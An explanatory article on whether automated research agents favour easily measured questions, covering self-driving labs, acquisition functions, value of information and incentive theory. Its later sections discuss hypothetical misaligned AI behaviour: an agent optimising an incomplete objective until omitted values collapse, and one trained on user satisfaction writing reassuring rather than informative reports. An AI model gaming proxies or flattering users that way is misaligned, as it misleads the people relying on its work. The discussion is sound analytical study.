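# Do automated research agents neglect important questions that are hard to measure?

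## Automated research agents and the choice of what to study

An automated research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out research steps, such as forming hypotheses and running experiments, with little human direction. In the 2000s, before today's language models, the computer scientist Ross King and colleagues built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about the genes of baker's yeast, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. Agents that run on large language models now do similar work in chemistry, biology, materials science and AI research.

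All of these systems depend on feedback, which is easier to get on some questions than on others. Agents and the people who use them may therefore favour questions that are easy to answer over harder questions that matter more.

Research agents get feedback mainly from simulators and self-driving laboratories. A simulator is a program that computes the likely result of an experiment, so an agent can try thousands of candidates without running physical experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, robots run the experiments, and software interprets the results and uses them to choose the next experiment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that robots without such software do not make a laboratory self-driving. A well-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the products with X-rays. Sisson (2026),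 in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, puts its pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher.

### One turn of the closed loop

A closed loop is a repeated cycle of proposing, measuring and updating. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one in enough detail to follow. The agent had to find the oxidant and dose that produce the most of a certain dye from the compound p-toluidine. One plate held 28 tiny reactions in separate wells: six oxidant systems at four doses each, plus four controls. The measuring instrument separates the contents of a well and weighs the molecules.

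Before the loop starts, a researcher approves the objective, the metric, the measuring method, the number of injections and the wells the agent may use. The agent begins each turn by reading the saved record of the campaign, including all earlier results. It then picks a well and submits a request. Ordinary software refuses any request outside the approved limits. If the request passes, the instrument injects the sample, and a background program wakes the agent when the result file arrives. The agent looks for the dye's signature in the data, decides whether the run worked (it flagged two wells as probable failed transfers), updates its ranking of the oxidants and picks the next well. During the longest stretch without a message from a researcher, about eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

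In the physical campaign, the researcher eventually told the agent to measure every well, so the agent could decide only the order and the repeats. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the stored data with fixed injection limits. When the agent was free to choose wells, it reached the best one at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

Many self-driving laboratories choose the next experiment with a formula, called an acquisition function, instead of a language model. The function scores every possible experiment, for instance by how good the result is likely to be and how uncertain that prediction is, and the laboratory runs the one with the highest score.

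### Who chooses what

Picking the next well is the lowest of four levels at which someone has to choose.

| Level of choice | In the dye campaign | Who usually decides in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Organic chemistry | People |
| Question | Which oxidant, at which dose, gives the most dye? | People; agents in a few narrow domains |
| Quantity to optimise | Strength of the dye's signal in each well | People, sometimes by approving an agent's draft |
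| Next experiment | Which well to inject | The agent, within approved limits |

King writes that people still pick the domain and largely fix the instruments, the permitted actions and the objective in advance, and that present systems rarely decide which problems are important. King is an enthusiast who thinks progress toward machines capable of Nobel-quality discoveries is ahead of schedule, but sceptics describe the same division of labour. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) review some of the field's best-known results, including a drug candidate for an eye disease and millions of predicted crystal structures. They observe that in each case human researchers specified the problem, supplied the data and defined success. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a person also set the agenda in the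 Virtual Lab, where a team of language-model agents designed antibody fragments in simulated meetings.

The available evidence suggests that people still set the research agenda at AI companies, where agents might be expected to have the most control because the companies' own staff build them. The most direct evidence, cited in Kanke's *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well agents judge experiments before running them, comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a report covering February and March 2026, METR assessed agents inside four frontier labs (companies that build the most capable models) and saw no sign that these companies depended on agents to decide what to research or how to spend money. Finding no evidence doesn't rule the practice out, and the report covers only two months early in a year of fast change, but later statements from the companies point the same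 way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, while people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI adds that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decision about what to study takes a paragraph to write down and the code that follows takes thousands of lines.

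Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents worked on a problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Anthropic calls the project open-ended. In a stricter sense, a research task is open-ended only if it has no agreed numerical score for progress. This project had one, so it provides little evidence about what agents would do without a score. Anthropic also counts research taste, the skill of judging which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, as an advantage that people hold for now.

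There are exceptions at the middle levels. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, Adam's successor. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) reports that the new system identifies biological questions on its own, though only about yeast. The boundary can also move during a campaign. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes a system whose operator redefines the objective while the experiment runs, by voting individual measurements up or down.

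Even when people choose the research questions, agents can affect their choices. Bisht and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of innovation. Under "demand-pull", researchers ask what people need and build for it, while under "technology-push" they take a powerful tool and look for problems that suit it. They consider AI in science almost entirely technology-push. Their main example is the search for solid battery electrolytes, the material through which ions pass between a battery's electrodes. Software can now generate candidate materials with almost any property a user specifies. Someone still has to decide whether to specify ionic conductivity or to work on stability at the electrodes, ease of manufacture or recyclability, and the system follows that decision. Important questions may therefore be neglected because of an agent's own choices, or because people pick questions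 that an agent can make headway on. These two causes would need different remedies, and much of the evidence bears on only one of them.

### What makes a question measurable

Measurability has at least four components, and a question can do well on one and badly on another.

How hard a question is to measure depends partly on the cost and speed of testing an answer. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and program search, a system can check a candidate solution at negligible cost, often as soon as it has produced one, whereas a biomedical test is slow and costly and settles only part of the question. Materials science falls between the two. According to Bisht and colleagues, a quantum-mechanical calculation of a material's stability takes hours, while an attempt to make the material can take months. Cost and speed depend on equipment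 as much as on the question, since an agent that controls one instrument can cheaply measure whatever that instrument can detect.

Noise is the spread in results when nothing of interest has changed. In the dye campaign, the relative uncertainty of a measurement was about 13%, and three of the oxidant systems gave results too close for Liu and colleagues to rank. An experimenter can usually reduce noise by running more repeats, at greater cost.

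Predictive validity is different because repeating a measurement does not improve it. Researchers often measure a proxy in place of the outcome that matters. The proxy's predictive validity is how well its ranking of candidates matches their ranking on that outcome. In medicine, *Model validity for preclinical studies in precision medicine* defines it by whether results in a model, such as a diseased mouse, predict outcomes in humans. A measurement can be cheap, fast and precise and still have low predictive validity. Drug research is a reason to take this problem seriously. Scannell and Bosley (2016) point out in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge technical gains.

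### Measurability bias and what resembles it

Warnings about easy measurement long predate AI. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan's *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964) tells of a drunkard who looks for his keys under a streetlight, though he dropped them elsewhere, because the light is better there. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look, or where data already exist, instead of where the answer is likely to be. Khurana's *Streetlight Effects* (2023) finds it in medical researchers who work with convenient data or with surrogate markers (laboratory readings that stand in for patient outcomes), and attributes its appeal to low risk.

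Unlike the drunkard, who knows that he dropped his keys elsewhere, an institution that commits the McNamara fallacy mistakenly believes that what it can't measure doesn't matter. The fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary who tracked progress in the Vietnam War through statistics such as enemy body counts. Following a 1972 description by the social researcher Daniel Yankelovich, Bisht and colleagues set out four steps. The institution measures whatever is easy to measure, disregards what it can't quantify, assumes that what it disregarded is unimportant, and finally denies that it exists.

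Neither idea establishes how much attention to easy questions is too much. When two questions are equally valuable, it is reasonable to prefer the one that takes fewer resources to study. Measurability bias therefore means favoring easily measured questions more than their value and the resources they require justify. Part of a question's value is its value of information, the expected gain from the better decisions that a measurement allows.

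Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 50 units. It could spend the whole budget on one hard question, whose answer is worth 100, or on fifty easy questions that cost 1 each. If each easy answer is worth 5, the fifty are worth 250 together, and passing over the hard question is sensible. If each is worth only 1, they are worth 50 together, and a laboratory that still prefers them shows measurability bias. In both cases the laboratory studies fifty easy questions and no hard one, so a count of easy questions cannot by itself establish bias. Slow, noisy or weakly predictive measurements also lower a study's expected value, so the benchmark already marks down questions that are hard to measure, and bias is any markdown beyond that.

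Two other failures look similar. In the first, the agent studies the right question but optimises a poor proxy. This could easily have happened in the dye campaign. Two of the oxidant systems used up nearly all the starting material but yielded less than a tenth as much dye as the best condition, so an agent that scored wells by how much starting material they used up would have preferred worse conditions. A better measurement fixes this without changing the question. In the second, the agent keeps the same question and quantity but fails to look in unmeasured regions. Bisht and colleagues worry that AI systems will keep proposing the two or three electrolyte families that dominate the published literature. A sample from an unfamiliar family might cost no more to test, but there is little data on such families. This is a form of the streetlight effect, and an acquisition function that gives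 more weight to uncertainty can reduce it without any new view of what matters.

### Yardsticks of importance

Neglect is hard to study because it requires a judgement of which questions are important that does not depend on the agents' choices or on ease of measurement. If a study counted a question as important because many papers report results on it, questions that are easy to measure would score well by construction, and the study could hardly detect neglect.

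Expert ratings are the most direct measure of a question's importance. Experts can rate a question before anyone has worked on it, including questions that nobody ever takes up. But they can also share a mistaken view. Bisht and colleagues cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out. Fellow scientists were hostile for several years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. Later breakthroughs, a second possible measure, would have vindicated Shechtman, but only decades later. They also can't be used to judge questions that could have led to a breakthrough but that nobody pursued.

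Comparing an agent's choices with the later literature gives an answer sooner. Kanke lists studies that test whether models can predict which directions researchers will pursue or which will gain attention, and another in which a model suggests what a project should do next and the suggestion is compared with what the researchers did. Such data are plentiful, but they record what people chose to study. If people favour measurable questions, an agent that copied their choices exactly would share that preference and still get a perfect score.

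Medicine also has a measure of need called disease burden, usually counted as the years of healthy life that a population loses to a disease. It does not depend on what scientists find convenient to study, although the estimates are least reliable where health records are poor. It also does not show whether research could reduce the burden, so a heavy burden with little research may reflect neglect or a lack of promising leads. Mathematics and materials science have no comparable measure.

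## Theory: when low measurement cost is a good reason to choose a question

To recognise measurability bias, we need to know how strongly an agent should prefer easy questions, given their value and measurement cost. Decision theory gives an answer for simple cases, and designers of acquisition functions have worked out approximations for harder ones.

### What a measurement is worth

The value of information is the expected payoff of the best decision after a measurement, minus the expected payoff of the best decision without it. Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to scale up a new compound. Scaling up gains 100 if the compound works and loses 50 if it doesn't, and the chance that it works is 0.3. Without further evidence, scaling up has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so the laboratory does nothing and gets 0. With a perfect test, it would scale up only a working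 compound, for an expected payoff of 0.3 × 100 = 30. The perfect test is therefore worth 30, which is the most the laboratory should pay for it. By the same calculation, a test that is right 80% of the time is worth 17, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth 4.

A test that is right 53% of the time carries some information but is worth nothing, because even after a positive result, scaling up would have a negative expected payoff and the laboratory would do nothing. About 200 such independent readings combined would be right about 80% of the time and worth about 17. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that information need not have diminishing returns, and *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains why the first small amount can have no value. One practical consequence, which Frazier and Powell draw in *Paradoxes in learning and the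 marginal value of information*, is that a laboratory with many identical candidates and a limited budget often does better to ignore some of them completely than to spread its measurements evenly.

An agent that evaluates measurements one at a time may drop a hard question because no single measurement seems worth making, even if making many of them would be worthwhile.

### How a closed loop scores experiments

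To compute the exact value of information for a long campaign, an agent would have to plan for every possible sequence of results, so closed loops use shortcuts. In Bayesian optimisation, a common method for automated experiments, a statistical model predicts the result of each untried experiment and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual acquisition functions for working scientists.

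The table applies several scores to an example from *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025). A laboratory already has a result worth 10 and can use only its best result. Experiment A yields a result worth 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0. Experiment B yields a result worth 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise 0. Each experiment costs 1.

| Score | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
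| Probability of improvement | Chance of beating the best result so far | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Expected improvement | Average gain over the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero gain | 2 | 1.6 |
| Upper confidence bound | Predicted result plus a multiple of its uncertainty (here one standard deviation) | 14 | 10.8 |
| Expected improvement per unit cost | Expected improvement divided by the experiment's cost | 2 | 1.6 |
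| Gittins index | The result in hand that would make the experiment just fail to be worth its cost | 12 | 13 |

Only the Gittins index ranks B first, which is the better choice. If B succeeds, the laboratory stops with 18, and if it fails, A is still available. Starting with B yields 11.4 on average after costs, compared with 11.3 for starting with A. The other scores miss this because they are calculated as if the next experiment were the last. The loss is small here, but Scully and Terenin point to cases where it is arbitrarily large. Yu and colleagues defend short-sighted scores on the grounds that the statistical model is itself an approximation, so elaborate planning based on it is often not worthwhile unless the laboratory can run only a few experiments.

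Two other methods don't fit in the table. Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the truth at random from the model and runs the experiment that would be best if that version were correct. The knowledge gradient, which Frazier (2018) derives in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, is how much an experiment is expected to raise the highest predicted value among all candidates, tested or not. It therefore includes the value of what an experiment reveals about other candidates, which expected improvement leaves out.

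### Where dividing by cost goes wrong

The simplest way to take cost into account is to divide by it. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) describes expected improvement per unit cost as the most popular cost-aware score.

Dividing value by cost works well when values add up. A planner who picks the items with the highest value per unit cost until the budget runs out, and switches to the single most valuable item if that alone is worth more, gets at least half of the best possible total. But *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that values don't add up in an optimisation campaign. A laboratory that finds a hundred mediocre catalysts, for example, will use only the best one.

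For campaigns of that kind, they proved that choosing experiments by expected improvement per unit cost can do arbitrarily worse than the best plan. In a rough version of their construction, a laboratory has a budget of 101 and a best result of 0. One costly experiment would use the whole budget, and its result has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The alternatives are 101 cheap experiments, which cost 1 each and have results with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Expected improvement per unit cost is 0.399 for a cheap experiment and 0.395 for the costly one, so the laboratory runs a cheap one. It can then no longer afford the costly experiment, so it spends the rest of its budget on cheap ones. The best of the 101 cheap results averages about 2.5, while the costly experiment would have produced an average gain of about 40. The gap grows without limit as the cheap experiments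 become smaller and more numerous. The score fails because it measures each small gain against the current best result, which later results will probably exceed anyway.

Ignoring cost can be just as bad. If the cheap experiments have a standard deviation of 99, the costly one still has the highest expected improvement, so a laboratory that ignores cost spends its whole budget on it for an average gain of 40. The cheap experiments together would have produced a gain of about 250. In tests on eight problems, Astudillo and colleagues found that scores that ignore cost did worst on some problems and scores divided by cost did worst on others.

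The Gittins index takes cost into account differently. It comes from a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. A searcher faces several closed boxes, knows the cost of opening each one and the odds of what is inside, and may keep only the best prize. The index of a box with prize v and opening cost c is the number g for which the average of max(v − g, 0) equals c. If the box holds a prize v with probability p and is otherwise empty, g is v − c/p. The searcher opens the box with the highest index and stops once the best prize in hand is at least as large as every remaining index. Weitzman proved that no other strategy does better on average if the boxes' contents are independent.

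Xie and colleagues adapted the index to Bayesian optimisation by recalculating it after each result. It matched or beat the strongest alternatives on most problems of moderate difficulty, but did poorly on a robot-pushing task. They acknowledge that dividing by cost works well on many practical problems. The theorem therefore shows that the simple ratio can fail badly, but not how often it does so in laboratories.

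Research often starts with an easy measurement and moves to a harder one only if the first looks promising. In *The Staged Pandora's Box*, Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026) extended the index to this case and proved it optimal when candidates are independent. When measuring one candidate gives information about another, no rule that scores each candidate separately is always optimal. Even a perfect planner's order of work can depend on whether an early measurement counts as a usable result or only guides later choices. In one family of two-candidate problems they studied, the best plan always starts with the first candidate if early measurements of the second don't count, but if they do, the best starting point switches back and forth as the initial beliefs change.

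### A budget of 100

The effect of what counts is easier to see in an example where values do add up. An agent has a budget of 100 units and can try each question once. There are 100 easy questions, of which 30 are worth 10 each and 70 are worth 2 each. An attempt at an easy question uses 1 unit and succeeds half the time. There is also one hard question worth 400, and an attempt at it uses 40 units and succeeds with probability 0.3.

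The expected value per unit of cost is 5 for the better easy questions, 3 for the hard question and 1 for the minor easy questions. An agent that counts all value tries the thirty better easy questions (150), the hard question (120) and thirty of the minor ones (30), for a total expected value of 300. This is the best plan within the budget, and it leaves forty minor questions untried.

Now suppose an agent earns credit only for results that cost under 10 to obtain. It gets no credit for the hard question, however successful it is, so it spends the whole budget on the hundred easy questions, which yields 220.

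Automation then cuts the cost of each easy question tenfold, to 0.1, so all the easy questions together cost 10. The agent that counts all value answers them and the hard question, spending 50 and producing a value of 340. The other agent also answers all the easy questions. It has 90 left, more than twice the cost of the hard question, but still doesn't try it.

| Cost of an easy question | Cost of the hard question | Agent that counts all value | Agent with credit only for results under 10 |
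|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 300, tries the hard question | 220, doesn't try it |
| 0.1 | 40 | 340, tries the hard question | 220, doesn't try it |
| 0.1 | 4 | 340, tries the hard question | 340, tries the hard question |

Low measurement cost does not by itself cause neglect of harder questions. In the second row, when easy questions become cheaper, an agent with the right incentives can spend the savings on harder work. Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *New Things Under the Sun*, makes a similar point about the drunkard who looks for his keys under a streetlight. A clear-headed person who knows that the keys are in the field won't search under the light, and it is hard to see how the light could make that person worse off. Clancy makes an exception for groups whose members learn from one another's results, and a model of the streetlight effect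 among human researchers captures this exception.

### What does cause neglect

Researchers who get credit only for short-term progress can neglect more informative measurements even when every measurement costs the same. *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2018) models researchers who study the same question one after another. All results are public, and each researcher picks the measurement that most improves the current estimate. In the paper's example of research on sleep loss and depression, earlier researchers have developed methods for measuring cortisol, a hormone present in saliva, while measuring dopamine directly requires invasive procedures. Later researchers therefore tend to measure cortisol, even if dopamine would be more informative in the long run.

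An example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. Each use of a crude instrument adds 1 unit of precision to the estimate. A better instrument is ten times as sensitive but has a large unknown offset, so an uncalibrated reading adds only about 0.01. A calibration run adds nothing by itself, but the next reading then adds about 50. A researcher credited for only one period chooses the crude instrument, and so does every successor. A researcher credited for two periods calibrates first, because that adds about 50 units in total, while using the crude instrument twice adds 2. Liang and Mu prove that such traps can make learning arbitrarily slow compared with the best plan. In their model, a policymaker can break a trap by rewarding researchers for what they learn over many periods or by providing enough kinds of information.

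Another cause is uncounted value. Suppose the agent's score registers only 100 of the hard question's 400, perhaps because the rest lies in a better understanding of a mechanism. Expected credit per unit of cost is then 0.75, below even the minor easy questions, and at the original prices the agent spends everything on easy questions. If these become ten times cheaper, the agent has money left over and tries the hard question after all, since some credit is better than none. Partial undercounting therefore matters most when the budget is tight. If the score registers none of the value, spare money doesn't help. (A score can also reward results that work against the goal, which is a different problem.)

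If the supply of easy questions is unlimited, the agent has no spare money. At the original prices, the minor questions still would not displace the hard one, because they return 1 per unit of cost and it returns 3. At a tenth of the price, they return 10, and the 40 units that the hard question needs would buy 400 minor attempts with an expected value of 400, compared with 120 for the hard question. If the attempts are worth that much, the agent is right to drop the hard question. But that is a large assumption, because later answers in a long series may repeat earlier ones or matter to fewer people. If the additional minor questions are worth less than 0.6 each, the hard question is the better use of the money, and an agent that keeps scoring them at 2 shows measurability bias, however carefully it compares value with cost.

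The usual stopping rule does little to keep an agent from continuing with easy experiments. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that the Gittins index and expected improvement per unit cost lead to the same rule, which is to stop when no remaining experiment has an expected improvement greater than its cost. As the cost of an easy experiment approaches zero, almost any expected improvement is enough to continue.

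In some fields, the supply of questions whose answers a computer can check already looks very large. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, after the company had posed about 4,000 open problems to an internal model. An average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of these problems may be important, so the release isn't evidence of neglect, but an agent in such a field won't soon run out of checkable questions. DeBardeleben also cites an experiment in which Pal and colleagues ran an idea-generating system for up to 2,000 rounds. The number of distinct concepts kept growing, but after a few hundred rounds new ones no longer took the system further from its starting point. This fits the suspicion that later ideas add less, though distance from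 the start is only a rough guide to value.

### The opposite hypothesis

Automation could also reduce measurability bias by lowering the cost of hard measurements. In the last row of the table, the hard question costs 4, which is within the credit limit, and both agents try it. A smaller cut, from 40 to 20, would change nothing for the agent with the limit, because the cost would still exceed it.

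Different technologies make different measurements cheaper. Clancy compares some tools to streetlights, which help only near what researchers already know, and others to floodlights, which illuminate a whole field. A robot that prepares difficult samples overnight, or a simulation good enough to rule out most candidates before an expensive test, could make neglected questions feasible to study.

DeBardeleben gives reasons to expect less. As machine reasoning becomes abundant, physical measurements become the scarce resource, because accelerator hours and telescope time remain fixed. Closed-loop laboratories help most where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardized, and less with field campaigns, large facilities and unrepeatable observations. DeBardeleben grants that capable agents should also get better at choosing and checking experiments, but reasoning can't supply a measurement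 that nobody has made. DeBardeleben starts from a hypothetical world of abundant machine reasoning and reports no measured trend in costs, so the argument identifies where the optimistic hypothesis is likely to fail but doesn't show that it does.

Both hypotheses predict many more answers to questions that are easy to measure, so an increase in those answers doesn't support either one. They differ on questions that are hard to measure. If automation worsens the bias, agents should pass over valuable hard questions even when they have money to spare, and the share of effort spent on those questions should fall by more than the change in relative costs justifies. Agents should then return to them if credit horizons are longer or scoring is more complete, even if costs stay the same. If automation reduces the bias, work on a hard question should increase after measuring it becomes cheaper, with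 incentives unchanged, and mostly in fields where laboratories can standardise the measurement. The two hypotheses could hold in different fields. The most informative cases are those where a hard measurement has become much cheaper while the rules for credit have stayed the same. If agents in those cases still avoid questions that are worth the new cost, cost was not the main obstacle.

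## Theory: what happens when agents optimise a stand-in for what matters

So far, each question has had a known value. In practice, nobody can give an agent a question's true value, so the agent works towards a proxy, such as a benchmark score or a count of confirmed predictions. Economists worked out how such proxies affect human employees long before AI agents could do research.

### Paying for the measurable part of a job

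Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why so many workers receive fixed wages even when their employers can measure output well. One example is the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that the tests cover.

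In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, at a personal cost that depends on the whole mix. The employer benefits from every task but has only noisy measurements of performance, and none for some tasks. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The worker adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. The employer foresees this and sets the bonus rates to maximise the benefits minus the worker's costs, including the burden of an income that fluctuates with measurement noise.

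Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only one of them. If the worker puts some effort into both, the best bonus rate for the measured task is

(b₁ − d × b₂) / (1 + R)

where b₁ and b₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. R grows with the measurement noise and with the worker's dislike of risk. Take b₁ = 1, b₂ = 3 and an exact measurement, so that R = 0. If d is 0.2, the best rate is 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. If d is 0.5, the best rate is −0.5, so the employer should discourage a useful task that it can measure perfectly. When the tasks support each other, d is negative and the measured task deserves a larger bonus than it would on its own.

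Rewards do the most damage when effort is fully interchangeable, so that an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this case to a home remodelling contractor whose punctuality is measurable but whose courtesy and attention to detail are not. They proved that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best bonus is zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. For example, suppose the contractor will work 10 hours for a fixed wage, and the value of the job is measured hours multiplied by unmeasured hours. Without a bonus, the homeowner can ask for five hours of each and get a value of 25. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, moves all the hours to the measured part, so the job is worth nothing even if the contractor now works 12 hours.

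An AI agent's computing budget is interchangeable in the same way. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who write contracts, since both have to translate what they want into something they can implement, and the translation leaves gaps. But the fixed wage works in the model only because people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. An AI agent might do the same when it follows instructions, but it might not if its training has rewarded only scored work. We can't tell from the model which is the case.

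Holmstrom and Milgrom also concluded that an employer with two workers should give the most measurable tasks to one, with strong bonuses, and the remaining tasks to the other, with weak bonuses. A laboratory could similarly reserve a separate budget and agent for questions without a score, if it can separate scored and unscored work.

### Objectives that leave something out

The employer in this model knows about the unmeasured task and sets the bonus accordingly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a designer gives a machine an incomplete objective and leaves it to pursue that objective.

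In the model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. The machine's objective covers only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise its score. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one in its objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

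Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the objective. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The table shows one possible path. Its starting levels are chosen for illustration, and no attribute can fall below zero.

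| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Machine's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout. Total value rises at first, because the attributes in the objective were scarce at the start, but then falls below its starting level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns how large the loss can become. Its condition is that trade-offs turn bad when the machine pushes them far enough in any direction. Formally, for every level of value, the set of achievable states worth at least that much must be closed and bounded. They proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the following result: for every incomplete objective and every value, however low, optimisation ends at or below that value if some omitted attribute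 can fall far enough.

Research often fails to meet that last requirement, because existing knowledge about a question doesn't normally disappear when nobody studies it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if the omitted attributes stay constant and the objective values the others correctly, every gain in the score is a real gain. Neglect then makes science progress less than it could have, like the agent in the earlier budget example that produced 220 instead of 300, but it doesn't make science go backwards.

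Two other assumptions fit research poorly. The model assumes that once resources are fully used, more of one attribute always means less of another, but in research the answer to an easy question can make a hard one easier to study. The model also assumes that the machine optimises without end, whereas a research campaign stops when its budget runs out, possibly while it is still making real gains.

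The theorem applies better to things that can decline through neglect. Laboratories can lose the skills needed for a difficult technique if nobody practises it, and too many easy results can use up reviewers' time. An agent that drew resources away from either could leave science worse off than before.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting a person revise the objective at regular intervals. They proved that this improves matters if the person always includes the attributes that matter most at that moment, the machine wastes nothing, and the world changes little between revisions. Bisht and colleagues argue that the right objective in research changes as results come in. That is a reason to revise it often. But someone has to notice which omitted attribute has become important, which is hardest for attributes nobody measures.

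### Goals that trial and error can reach

An agent may also neglect hard-to-measure goals because its training has made it less capable of pursuing them. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argued in *What failure looks like* that as machine learning improves, it will help people more with goals they can easily measure than with other goals they care about. A learning system tries something, receives a score and adjusts, which works for any goal that can be scored quickly and reliably. For other goals, data still help, but someone must understand why an action should lead to a good outcome.

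*What failure looks like* illustrates the difference with pairs of goals, such as reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. The pair most relevant to research is reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge of the world. A user's satisfaction with a research report is easy to record, and an agent trained on it could learn to write reassuring reports.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's scenarios don't fit what economists know about agents who serve their employers badly. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* quotes Hanson's main example, a twelve-year-old monarch who needs agents to manage a kingdom. Hanson finds it far from obvious that more capable agents make the child worse off on average, and suspects they make the child better off.

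Hanson's reply is strong against the claim that better agents make their employers worse off overall, but weaker against the claim that agents neglect what is hard to measure. If the agents become ten times better at collecting taxes and twice as good at keeping the peace, the child gains from both but may come to judge the kingdom by its tax receipts. Research agents could likewise speed up work on every question while shifting attention towards the measurable ones.

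Another reply is that people will notice the problem and correct it. In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman told Christiano that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and largely undo effects such as manipulation by systems that maximise clicks. Past failures of optimisation have often been easy to see. When the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to plan his own diet, the result included 500 gallons of vinegar, and he changed the program. A research programme that omits an important question shows no such obvious error, because all its answers may be correct and useful. To correct the omission, someone has to compare what the programme studied with what it could have studied.

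A weak point in Christiano's argument is its empirical assumption that skill learned on scored tasks doesn't transfer well to unscored ones. If agents trained on checkable problems also become good at judging uncheckable ones, the gap need not grow. Experiments with agents are needed to test this assumption.

### How much a better proxy is worth

Many research tasks amount to choosing the best of many candidates by a proxy. Scannell and Bosley modelled such choices in their paper on the falling productivity of drug research, mentioned earlier. They compared two ways to improve a search: testing more candidates, and using a test with higher predictive validity, which they treat as the correlation between the test's results and the outcome that matters.

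In a simplified version, each candidate has a true value and a proxy score, which are jointly normal with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and correlation r. A candidate with proxy score x then has an expected true value of r × x. If a laboratory tests n candidates and picks the one with the highest proxy score, the expected true value of its pick is r times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

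| Candidates tested | Average proxy score of the best | Average true value if r = 0.5 | Average true value if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 1.46 |

A laboratory that tests 100 candidates with the better proxy gets 1.25, while one that tests 10,000 with the worse proxy gets only 1.16. The second laboratory would need about 40,000 candidates to match the first, 400 times as many. The expected maximum grows very slowly with n, so extra candidates help less and less, whereas the correlation multiplies the whole result. Offsetting even a drop in correlation from 0.5 to 0.4 takes about seven times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley, who were considering drug assays, found a larger effect in searches for rare successes, where a change of 0.1 in the correlation could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change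 in the efficiency of brute-force testing.

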